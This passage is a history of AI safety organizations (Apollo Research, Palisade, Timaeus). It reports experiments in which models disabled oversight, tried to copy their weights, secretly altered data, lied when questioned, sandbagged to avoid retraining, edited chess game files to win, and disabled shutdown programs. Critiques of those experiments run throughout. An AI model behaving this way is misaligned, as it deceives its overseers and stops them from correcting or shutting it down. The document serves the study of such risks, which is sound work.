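In late 2024, OpenAI let Apollo test o1, a new model that reasoned at length before answering, ahead of its full release. Apollo looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. OpenAI (2024) summarized the tests in o1's system card, the safety document it published with the model.

In each test, Apollo gave the model a goal, told it to pursue that goal strongly, and set it to work alone on a computer. The model then came across clear evidence that its developers or users wanted something else. It could adopt their goal, openly keep to its own, or pretend to cooperate while secretly pursuing its own. Apollo counted only the last as scheming, and designed the scenarios so that scheming was the best way to achieve the assigned goal.

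In one scenario, the model learned that a monitoring system would lead to its shutdown, and Apollo recorded whether it tried to turn the monitoring off. In another, it found memos about its replacement by a newer model and could try to copy its own weights over the new ones. In a third, it had a routine data-processing job and could quietly change the data to suit its goal. The table shows how often each model did these things. The last column covers runs in which o1 had a goal but was not told to pursue it strongly.

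| Behavior | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1, no strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned off oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Tried to copy its weights | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Secretly changed data | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

Apollo then questioned the models about what they had done. When asked about changing data, o1 denied it or gave a false explanation in 99% of cases, compared with 71% for o1-preview, an earlier version. When asked about turning off oversight, o1 lied 98% of the time and o1-preview never did. In 37% of scenarios in a separate test, o1 followed its developers' goal when it appeared to be under evaluation and switched to its own when it appeared to be in normal use.

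OpenAI did not let Apollo see o1's full reasoning, so Apollo had to prompt the model for short summaries. Apollo thought o1 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through deception because it was not good enough at working alone, but the tests did not measure that risk directly.

Apollo ran similar tests on other companies' models and reported that two of Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 could all scheme. Hobbhahn later told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, about a test in which the researchers gave the models no goal. While working, the models discovered that their developers would remove their mathematical ability if the models did too well on some arithmetic problems. They often reasoned that they wanted to keep the ability, then deliberately got enough answers wrong to avoid losing it, a behavior known as sandbagging.

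### Objections, and what survived them

The most detailed criticism came from Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, one of Apollo's clients. They compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, without working out how often such combinations would appear by chance. They had also prompted the animals without noticing.

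Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in many studies of scheming, including Apollo's. A model that is told only its goal matters, then pursues that goal against its developers' wishes, may only be following instructions. They compared this to a harmless test with the same structure, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert, let it learn that another is better, and find that it wavers between the two. Nobody would call that a threat to humanity. They also objected to claims that models "understand that they are scheming", since a model can play many characters, just as an actor can play a gangster without revealing any criminal desires.

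Apollo's own figures partly support them. Without the strong instruction, o1 changed data about a third as often and turned off oversight about a fifth as often, so the instruction accounted for most of the behavior, but not all of it. The model could also have followed the instruction openly, without lying about it afterwards. The sandbagging test avoids the problem of the instructed goal, but its designers still chose a situation in which underperforming was the obvious response. These percentages don't show how often a model would scheme in ordinary use.

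Apollo had been working on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A developer might argue that its model cannot reason its way to scheming, that the model could not do serious harm by scheming, or that the developer's controls would hold even if the model tried. Apollo's main conclusion from the December 2024 tests was that developers could no longer rely on the first argument in general. Contrived scenarios were enough to support this conclusion because the first argument is about what models are able to do. Apollo recommended that companies monitor the written reasoning of their most capable models, and planned to test the other two arguments next.

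The tests also gave Apollo much of the access its founders had hoped for. According to the Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo's evaluations appear in the system cards of later OpenAI models, including o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6.

### Training models not to scheme

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tried to train the behavior out of models. They needed something easier to score than scheming, so they looked for covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Training made these actions much rarer but did not eliminate them.

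The improvement was hard to interpret because the models were also getting better at recognizing tests, and they schemed less when they recognized one. A lower rate of scheming after training could mean that a model had become more honest or that it had become better at spotting the test. Some models looked for the program that would grade them in their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. Other passages of this reasoning had so many odd phrases, such as "disclaim vantage", that Hobbhahn could not tell whether the model had been scheming. This was awkward for Apollo, which had recommended reading models' reasoning as a safeguard.

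Hobbhahn expected the problem to grow as companies trained models on longer tasks. His example was a model told to cure cancer. Money, computing power and laboratory access would repeatedly help with the task, so training would reinforce the model's pursuit of them. Because people want these things too, deceiving them would sometimes be the model's best strategy. Tests of existing models can't confirm or refute this prediction about future training.

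In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research announced that it had moved its agenda from evaluations of scheming to a "Science of Scheming". It now mainly tries to predict whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Tests of current models became its second priority, useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses and for separating patterns that recur across models from the quirks of one.

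### Measuring reward-seeking

A July 2026 study by Apollo and OpenAI is an example of work on the new agenda. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, teaches models to seek reward. A reward-seeking model does what it expects the grader, the automated process that scores its results, to reward, even if its users or developers want something else.

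This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. The researchers needed a situation in which the two would behave differently. They changed the model's information through training, because a capable model might have recognized a test if the prompt had said that the grader and the users disagreed.

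They first generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, about a harmless matter of programming style. Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. The researchers trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used comprehensions:

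gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A negative gap would mean the model favored users. The documents have to describe both sides because, in early trials that mentioned only one, models attributed that side's preference to everyone else.

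The researchers tested the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to o3 at different points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, o3's preference for pleasing the grader grew during training. Its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

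The same technique gave a more worrying result when the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise |
| Later in training | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise |

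The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers generally prefer to compare odds, because percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100. In the later version, the odds of breaking the promise were about 6.7 to 1 in the first condition and 0.1 to 1 in the second, a difference of nearly a factor of 70. In the earlier version, the factor was only about two.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the programming tasks they tested. The trend was stronger on some of these tasks than on others. They also can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents. The versions of o3 they tested had no safety training, so the results do not describe the model that OpenAI released.

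Even so, this design addresses several of Summerfield and colleagues' complaints. It has control conditions and a check against known cases, and its conclusion rests on measured rates. It also returns to the question behind the model organism project that Apollo had to scale back in its first year, this time using a real training run at a leading company. But the method can't tell whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect a hidden aim, and only the second would be scheming.

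### From sparse autoencoders to parameter decomposition

Apollo's interpretability team began with the sparse autoencoders that Sharkey had worked on at Conjecture. It published an improved way to train them and supervised outside researchers who were applying them to language models. Meanwhile, it was privately working on its own framework, which led to the Local Interaction Basis, a method meant to describe a network through features that matter to its computation and interact with few others. Apollo published the method in May 2024 with mostly negative results. The team thought the theory was still useful, but admitted that it had moved to large models before the method clearly worked on small ones.

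By then the team was also losing confidence in sparse autoencoders, partly because they turn a network's activity into a list of separate features and ignore how those features are arranged. Some networks place the days of the week around a circle, so that a rotation turns each day into the next. A list of seven unrelated entries leaves out the circle that makes this possible. Autoencoders can also find distinctions that the network never uses. In *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Sharkey gave the example of a network that processes pictures of cats. A researcher might find separate patterns for cats in different positions, even though the network doesn't use the difference. The titles of the group's posts, listed on LessWrong's *Apollo Research (org)* page, show the team's change of mind. In May 2024 it was improving sparse autoencoders,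 and by January 2025 it was warning that the whole approach of interpreting activity "may be doomed".

The team responded by taking apart the network's weights instead of its activity. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed splitting the weights into components that add up to the original network. Each component should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed for any one input.

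A tiny network shows why all three are necessary. Suppose it takes two numbers, doubles the first and triples the second. A good decomposition has one component that doubles and one that triples, so the input (1, 0) needs only the doubling component. If a researcher left the network whole, the total would be right and only one component would be active at a time, but that component wouldn't be simple because it would do both operations. If the researcher split the doubling into two identical halves, each would be simple and the total would still be right, but the input (1, 0) would need two components instead of one.

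In a real network nobody knows the right components in advance, so the method has to learn them. Sharkey explained the procedure in Filan's interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). The researchers run the network on an input and estimate how much each component influenced the output. They run it again with only the most influential components, then adjust those components so that the output matches the original network's. After many inputs, each component should correspond to one mechanism.

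This worked on toy models but had serious practical flaws. Each component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components needed a hundred times the memory. The researchers also had to guess how many components an input would use, and a wrong guess could ruin the result. They estimated each component's influence from the effect of very small changes, so an essential component could look unimportant if it was already at its best setting.

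A second version fixed much of this. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used much smaller components and judged their importance by removing them. For each input, the method gives each component an importance score g between 0 and 1, then multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1. The network must still give the same output. A component with a score of 0 may vanish completely, so a low score is safe only when the network doesn't need the component. Training also penalizes high scores so that the method doesn't rate every component as important. The method recovered the known mechanisms in toy models where the first version had failed, but the researchers had not yet applied it to a language model.

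In one project, Apollo combined its two research programs as the founders had planned. It trained simple detectors, called probes, to recognize deception from a model's internal activity. Early results suggested that probes could be used alongside other safeguards but were not reliable enough to use alone.

### Why the interpretability team left

In December 2024 Apollo still meant to expand this work. It argued in its 18-month update that most interpretability research followed the priorities of the large AI companies and that an organization outside them should develop and challenge the field's methods. Apollo wanted to be that organization and was looking for a large funder. A philanthropic donor had already commissioned it to design a funding program for the whole field. As groundwork, Sharkey and coauthors at organizations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Timaeus and Goodfire reviewed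 the field's open problems (Sharkey, Chughtai, Batson et al., 2025).

By early June 2025 Sharkey had left for Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, and Braun and Bushnaq went too. The paper on the second version of parameter decomposition carries Goodfire's name, with a note that Braun and Bushnaq did most of their work on it at Apollo.

Sharkey gave the reasons on The Cognitive Revolution. Apollo's leaders had decided to "really double down on the evals side of things", which left the interpretability team "a bit in the lurch". Sharkey said everyone agreed this was the right step, praised Apollo's work and remained somewhat involved there. Goodfire was a natural destination because Sharkey had introduced two of its founders, Eric Ho and Tom McGrath, to each other. McGrath had also been one of Apollo's first official advisers.

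Money probably mattered as well. The host, Nathan Labenz, suggested that Goodfire's recent $50 million investment must have been attractive, since the work needs a lot of computing power and Apollo depended on philanthropy. Sharkey agreed. Evaluations would also have been the easier program for Apollo to keep, because governments and AI companies paid for them, while its basic interpretability research relied on donors its leaders were struggling to find.

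The research on parameter decomposition continued at Goodfire. In May 2026 the team described a third version of the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They applied it to a small language model and judged the approach more or less ready for larger ones. Stefan Heimersheim, another lead researcher on the first version, went to the nonprofit FAR.AI and then to Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's page *Stefan Heimersheim*.

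Apollo's founders wanted interpretability to reveal what models do not write down. Apollo still needs that evidence, and some of it now comes from AI companies. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that Anthropic used on the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of sampled episodes, the monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

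### Policy work and the fate of the 2023 plan

Apollo's policy work grew steadily after its first year, when it answered requests for advice from the United States, Singapore and the United Nations. It later contributed to the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Charlotte Stix, its head of governance, led the chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Apollo also published early research on the risks of models that companies use internally before release. It planned to open a Washington office in June 2026, and in September Hobbhahn told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

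Only three of the eight starting members, Hobbhahn, Akin and Scheurer, still appear on Apollo Research's team page. The organization left its sponsor in January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation with investors and a product for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026).

| Promise or plan in 2023 | What became of it by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Build behavioral tests for deception | Done. OpenAI and Anthropic have published results in their system cards, but tests are now Apollo's second priority |
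| Develop new interpretability methods | Produced parameter decomposition, which continued at Goodfire from 2025 |
| Combine tests and interpretability in one suite | Produced early deception probes, but most of the team's leaders left before Apollo built a full suite |
| Audit AI companies' models | Tests many models before release, with access that the companies decide |
| Advise governments and lawmakers | Done, in Britain, the European Union, the United States and elsewhere |
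| Warn the public if the tools prove inadequate | Hobbhahn gave such a warning to the US Senate in September 2026 |
| Leave Rethink Priorities within 6 to 12 months | Took more than two and a half years |
| Rely on donations if possible | Also took commercial contracts and, from 2026, investment |

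## Palisade Research: demonstrations of AI risk for the public and policymakers (2023)

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that Jeffrey Ladish founded in 2023, shows policymakers and the public what current AI systems can do, so that they can prepare for more dangerous ones. Apollo had staged one such demonstration for the Bletchley Park summit, but at Palisade these demonstrations were a main reason for doing research. Ladish wanted experiments that people outside the field could follow.

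Ladish had worked in computer security. According to Foresight Institute's *Jeffrey Ladish*, he helped build Anthropic's information security program through his consulting firm, Gordian. He had also spent a year or two working on biosecurity policy at Stanford.

### A charity from the start

Palisade seems to have started without a parent nonprofit, which METR had, or a fiscal sponsor, which Apollo had. Ladish formed a separate corporation in 2023, and the IRS recognized it as a 501(c)(3) charity in 2024, according to Granted's *Palisade Research Inc*. Palisade's 2024 tax filing, which the nonprofit database Siviq reproduces, lists three voting board members, two of them independent. It names Ladish as president, Kyle Scott as secretary and treasurer, and Blake Borgenson as a director.

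Jaan Tallinn was the first known donor. In its grant round for the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $401,627 for Palisade through a sister program, Lightspeed Grants, and $164,000 through the fund itself. Together these equal about 85% of the $669,000 in revenue Palisade reported for 2023, though some of the money may have counted toward the following year.

Open Philanthropy followed with $1,680,000 in June 2024, and another grant of $1,843,463 came in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Palisade Research*. Both were for general support. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Palisade Research* also show about $1.7 million from seven institutions in 2024, with Founders Pledge the largest at $726,000. Together with Open Philanthropy's first grant, that exceeds the $2.9 million in donations that Palisade reported for the year, so either some of Open Philanthropy's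 money came through one of the seven, or part of it counted toward another year. Palisade also earned $344,829 from consulting and research, about 11% of its revenue.

Palisade had three employees in 2024 and relied heavily on contractors. Contract research was its largest expense, at $545,117, and according to the filing, 18 people worked for it in Europe. Dmitrii Volkov, who leads the research, was one of the contractors.

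### The first agenda

The tax filing describes Palisade's mission as studying the offensive capabilities of today's AI systems "to better understand the risk of losing control to AI systems forever". These capabilities include hacking, deception and manipulation. Ladish told Filan (2024), in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, that an AI system trying to gain power would use these same skills as parts of a larger plan. He thought people who had seen what current systems could and couldn't do would find it easier to think about which abilities were still missing. He also wanted to test each generation of models against the last to show how fast they were improving.

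In the spring of 2024 Palisade was concentrating on deception, which involved collecting information about a target and then extracting more from that person by text or voice. Ladish guessed, but had not yet tested, that models could write a single phishing email about as well as a decent human. One of his trainees had also built a system that hired people through TaskRabbit. It got one worker to fill balloons and deliver them to an address, and another to buy greeting cards. Ladish didn't think this made anyone much more dangerous, but he expected it to surprise people.

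Filan asked whether Palisade could teach anything to someone who already used a chatbot regularly. Ladish answered, "At some level, no," and encouraged people to try the models themselves. But ordinary users don't see what a model can do when connected to other tools, such as a program that clones a voice and places a call. He also thought a model with a lot of special programming around it gives a preview of what a later model will do with very little of it.

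Palisade's first published work, from 2023, showed that people can easily undo the safety training of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Ladish considered this common knowledge among researchers and was surprised that many policymakers had never heard it. At a Senate forum, the technology critic Tristan Harris raised the work with Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, releases such models. Zuckerberg replied that people could already find the same information on the internet. Ladish agreed, but he was worried about future systems. He found that people were "really anchored on the current capabilities", which is a problem for Palisade because it uses demonstrations of current systems to warn about future ones.

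He also wanted experts to agree on red lines, meaning abilities that AI systems should not reach without much stronger precautions, and governments to enforce them. He said that if he were in charge, the leading companies would operate more like a nuclear weapons project than like technology firms. Palisade's job advertisement for a *Senior AI Researcher* describes an organization "aiming to slow potentially dangerous research". This aim gives skeptics a fair reason to look closely at how Palisade chooses its experiments.

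### Demonstrations and measurements

Ladish wanted Palisade both to demonstrate that AI models can behave in a given way and to measure how often they do. For a demonstration, researchers may search for a situation that brings out the behavior, and one well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that models never do it. To estimate how often the behavior happens across a range of situations, they have to choose those situations without favoring the ones that give striking results.

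Running a demonstration a hundred times doesn't make it a measurement of everyday behavior. Suppose a model cheats in 30 of 100 runs of one scenario. Its rate of cheating over all its work is

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the rate in one type of situation and each w is the share of the model's work that this type makes up. The experiment gives a single r, 30%, and no w. If the scenario represents one task in ten, it adds 3 percentage points to the overall rate. If it represents one task in 10,000, it adds 0.003.

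### The chess study

In early 2025 Palisade had language models play chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. The researchers suspected that reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step, would pursue goals more relentlessly than older models and get around obstacles even when people didn't want them to. One form of this is specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal in a way that the person who set it did not intend.

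The models could access the files that ran the game. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 edited the game state or other files in a substantial fraction of trials, without any suggestion that they should. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried this only after the researchers hinted that normal play would not work. Palisade's own summary in *Help keep AI under human control* adds that o1 sometimes disabled its opponent entirely, and that the effect was larger when the team repeated the experiment with o3.

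*Explanatory Engagement* describes the models as starting from a losing position, while Palisade mentions only the opponent. The difference hardly affects the interpretation, because a language model had almost no chance of beating Stockfish within the rules from any ordinary position. The models therefore had to choose between losing and breaking the rules.

The study shows that some reasoning models will find and use a way to break the rules without being told to. The contrast with the older models is more informative than the cheating itself, since both groups had the same opportunity to cheat. But the groups differed in more than their reasoning training, so the contrast alone can't establish the cause. The study also can't show how often models cheat at ordinary work, where they can usually succeed without cheating, or whether the models classified editing the files as cheating.

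*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026), a broader study, fills some of these gaps. It tested models from all the frontier developers in a set of different environments. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased specification gaming, and so did letting a model reason for longer. Standard countermeasures applied at runtime reduced it but did not eliminate it. In most environments at least one model rarely cheated, which suggests that the tests were not simply traps that any model would fall into.

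These results support Palisade's original suspicion, but they don't show whether models cheat because training rewarded them for similar tricks or because of the general style of reasoning they learn. Researchers would need access to the companies' training environments to find out, and most companies also hide all or part of their models' reasoning.

### Records that outsiders can check

In the talk *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, Volkov (2025) said that after one of Palisade's studies came out, a widely read Twitter thread accused the team of repeating extraordinary claims. The team contacted the critic and showed them the data, and the critic retracted the accusation. Volkov wanted Palisade's work to be solid enough for a Senate hearing, and complained that many AI papers come with only a few selected transcripts.

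Palisade borrowed its approach from the social sciences, where researchers often record every step between collecting data and publishing a result. Volkov used the chess study as his example:

1. An outside service records every exchange with a model as it happens, so nobody at Palisade can alter it later.
2. A language model and a human score the runs, and the team stores all the scores and data with the code. Anything missing from that store stays out of the paper.
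3. An automatic process rebuilds the charts and the paper itself from the stored data, so no figure depends on a file on one person's laptop.

A reader who doubts a percentage in a chart can trace it to the individual scores and then to the original transcripts. This protects well against invented quotations, lost data and arithmetic errors. But most criticism of demonstrations concerns the choice of scenario and the conclusions people draw from the result, which tracing the data doesn't address.

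### The shutdown experiments

Later in 2025, Palisade tested whether reasoning models would let people switch them off during a task. Some disabled the program meant to shut them down, and Palisade reported that this happened more often than its researchers had expected.

Critics objected that the instructions were ambiguous. A model that learns it will be shut down before it finishes a task may reasonably infer that its user wants the task done first. Its error would then be misjudging the user's priorities, which is much less alarming than a drive for self-preservation. Summerfield and colleagues made a similar objection to Apollo's tests, that a model pursuing an assigned goal may only be following instructions.

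Palisade answered that some models disabled the shutdown program even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. It also extended the tests from software to physical settings. Models there also sometimes prevented a shutdown they had been told to allow, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*.

An explicit instruction addresses part of the objection by making clear that the user wants the shutdown to work. But the model still has two instructions and may give the task priority, so the experiments are weak evidence that models care about their own survival. They are better evidence about whether people can control models, because someone trying to stop a malfunctioning system will often have given it a task beforehand and still needs the shutdown to work.

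Palisade's own explanation was that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. Representative Scott Perry made a stronger claim at a House hearing, saying that according to Palisade, AI had sometimes chosen "to further its goals as opposed to the goals of the people" who wrote the code. Palisade itself later wrote of models resisting shutdown to continue pursuing "their goals", a phrase that blurs the difference between a model's own goal and a task someone gave it.

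The two studies were very successful as publicity. Time magazine was the first to report the chess study, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, referred to it in a conference speech and on CNN. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentioned the shutdown results in the New York Times. Few organizations of Palisade's size get this much attention, but the people who saw the coverage may not have understood the limits of the experiments.

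### Hacking contests

Palisade's work on hacking got less attention but comes closer to measuring what AI systems can do. In 2024 Ladish told Filan that he wanted to compare human teams with AI systems in "capture the flag" contests, where participants break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. These contests have fixed tasks, clear scoring and human opponents.

The team first found that simple AI agents could solve most of the challenges on a standard benchmark, far more than earlier estimates suggested. In a live competition with the training company Hack The Box, AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges and matched the top human teams. GPT-5 later finished 25th across a group of elite contests, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. These rankings measure the component skills of hacking more directly than the ability to attack a defended company, because contest puzzles have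 known solutions and real networks may not. Palisade also runs a decoy server to watch for AI agents that are already attacking systems on the internet.

### A policy office and a video team

In 2024 Ladish described Palisade's public communication as "in the planning stages". The organization had produced no major videos or position papers, and its contact with government consisted mostly of conversations. By early 2026 Palisade's team page listed 18 people, including a head of policy and a head of science communication.

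Dave Kasten, a former management consultant for government agencies, joined in 2025 to run a permanent presence in Washington, which Ladish and others had previously only visited. In the year to late 2025, Palisade briefed dozens of policymakers, often to explain other people's research, such as METR's time horizons and the odd reasoning Apollo had found in OpenAI's models. Petr Lebedev, who leads communication, had spent four years as a writer and director at the science channel Veritasium. His team's videos reached 800,000 views on Instagram in just over a month.

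To fund this growth, Palisade launched a public appeal with Tallinn's help in late 2025, when it had enough money to last about seven months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $1,133,000 for Palisade and labeled $928,000 of it as a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only as other donors gave. The other $205,000 was an earlier advance. Palisade told donors that it could double their gifts up to the full $1,133,000.

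The fund offered matching pledges to attract new donors and make grantees less dependent on it, and it favored applicants who accepted such pledges. Eli Tyre, Palisade's head of strategy, also supports grantmaking at the fund. If the appeal reached its target, Palisade planned to keep operating through 2026, hire two to four research engineers and add two or three people to its communication team.

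### From what AI can do to what drives it

Palisade's purpose, audience and legal form have hardly changed since 2023, but its research has changed more. Its first agenda was mostly about AI abilities, and its research plans for 2026 don't include the phishing and persuasion work that occupied it in 2024. Its X profile now describes its subject as "the strategic capabilities and motivations of AI agents". The chess and shutdown studies led to much of this change, because they raised questions about why models behave as they do, which can't be answered by testing abilities.

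One of Palisade's two research programs for 2026 continues its work on AI abilities. Alongside hacking, Palisade planned to test for autonomous replication, the threat ARC Evals had started with. Palisade chose it partly because policymakers find it easy to grasp. In the Cognitive Revolution interview that spring, Ladish compared computing power to food for future AI systems. In June he appeared in a 45-minute program on the AI race by Australia's public broadcaster, ABC. Palisade was also beginning experiments with robots.

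The other program, on motivation, departs further from Palisade's earlier work. Palisade concedes that behavioral research, including its own, has mostly produced "existence proofs", which reveal little about when and why models misbehave. It now wants to vary prompts, settings and model versions systematically, which would bring its work much closer to measurement. It also plans to examine the internal activity of open-weight models, because it can study those without anyone's permission. To do the same with the strongest models, it would need access from the companies that it has warned people about for three years.

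## Timaeus: an organization built on one mathematical theory (2023)

Timaeus, which launched in October 2023, was built on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning from outside AI safety. Its founders believed they could use the theory to observe a neural network's abilities forming during training, and eventually to build safety tests that examine how a model works as well as what it does.

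### The founders and their first grant

Founders Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden both had master's degrees in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam. Hoogland had co-founded a health-technology startup and then worked as a research assistant in David Krueger's lab. Van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. The third founder, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, was a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had proposed the research agenda and became research director.

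The group began planning Timaeus in June 2023, around the time of a Berkeley conference on the theory. About 40 people attended in person and 140 online, according to the founders' grant proposal on Manifund, a website where selected individuals recommend small grants. After a retreat in Amsterdam and a hackathon in Melbourne, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) published *Announcing Timaeus* on October 22. They took the name from the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements to regular solids. The founders thought Plato was wrong about the elements but liked the idea that mathematics can explain nature.

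Timaeus started with a Manifund grant of $142,000, about a tenth of Apollo's first grant from Open Philanthropy. Evan Hubinger, one of the four people who led the grant, had supervised Hoogland in the MATS training program and was also an adviser to Timaeus. A charity called Ashgro was the fiscal sponsor. The founders said they could use another $500,000, and planned to raise $1 million to $5 million in the spring of 2024 if the research went well. Timaeus had no central office, and its staff worked remotely and met Murfet's students and other collaborators in online seminars and at workshops.

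### How the theory measures complexity

Training adjusts a network's parameters (its weights) to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Many settings of the parameters can give the same loss. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is always six times the input. Setting a to 2 and b to 3 works perfectly, as do 1 and 6 and infinitely many other pairs. Classical statistics often assumes that there is one best setting and that the loss rises in every direction away from it. Statisticians call models that break these assumptions singular, and the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory of how they learn.

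Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Consider all the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε gets smaller, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Two cases with a single parameter w show how this works:

- If the loss is w², it stays within ε as long as w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

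Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, a factor of ten. The second shrinks only from 0.63 to 0.2, a factor of about three. The curve w⁴ is flatter at the bottom, so the parameter can be specified less precisely, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that λ = d/2 if the data determine all d parameters of a model, and that every direction the data leave free lowers λ. The network with a and b has two parameters, but only their product matters, so near the solution (2, 3) λ is 1/2 instead of 1. Large neural networks have many such free directions. Researchers measure λ around one solution at a time and call the result the local learning coefficient.

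### Which solutions training should prefer

The theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which gives every setting of the parameters a probability based on how well that setting fits the data, instead of choosing one. With n training examples and no initial preference among settings, the probability is proportional to e^(−n × loss).

Suppose the lowest loss in some region of settings is L. Only settings within about 1/n of L contribute much to the region's total probability, and their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ. The region's weight is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy:

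F ≈ nL + λ log n

The learner prefers the region with the lowest F. If two solutions have equal loss, it chooses the one with the lower λ, a principle that Watanabe called internal model selection, according to *Patterning* (2026). If a simple solution competes with a more accurate but more complex one, the result depends on the amount of data, because nL grows faster than log n. In this made-up example, the simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, and the complex one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 30:

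| Training examples n | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169 | 297 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,345 | Complex |

The preference switches at about 20,000 examples. The theory treats this switch as a phase transition, like water turning to ice.

Companies instead train networks with gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments and ends with a single setting. The formula does not guarantee that gradient descent favors the same settings as the Bayesian learner. Some of the best evidence that it sometimes does comes from an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025), which Timaeus described in its review of 2024. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to work out a linear rule from examples in the prompt. A transformer could learn a general method that works for any rule, or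 memorize the rules in its training data and recognize which one applied. Memorizing gave a lower loss but had a higher λ, which rose with the number of rules.

The transformers memorized the rules when there were few and kept the general method when there were many. When the number was in between, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorizing. The formula describes this competition between accuracy and simplicity. The researchers already knew both candidate solutions in this experiment, but they would have to find the candidates first in a language model.

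### The founding bet

Timaeus called its approach developmental interpretability. Most interpretability researchers study trained networks, but Timaeus planned to study how a network's internal structure forms, much as a biologist learns about an animal by watching its embryo develop. The founders thought that important structures form in phase transitions and that changes in λ during training would reveal these transitions. Apollo's interpretability team also tried to use the geometry of the loss to understand networks.

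This could matter for safety because a dangerous ability might form before anyone has thought to test for it. The founders hoped that finding and understanding the transitions would lead to tools to stop models from developing dangerous abilities or values. They also planned "understanding-based evals", evaluations based on knowledge of a model's internal structure. Like Apollo's founders, they did not want to rely only on a model's behavior.

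The founders acknowledged the main weakness of their approach. Researchers had found phase transitions in some networks, but nobody knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for safety work. A sudden fall in the loss is also weak evidence of a phase transition, because it can have other causes. The first grant paid for a six-month project to test whether the approach was viable.

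### What the first four months answered

In its first progress report, from February 2024, Timaeus said it had needed to find out whether the theory was useful for real neural networks and whether structure forms in phase transitions.

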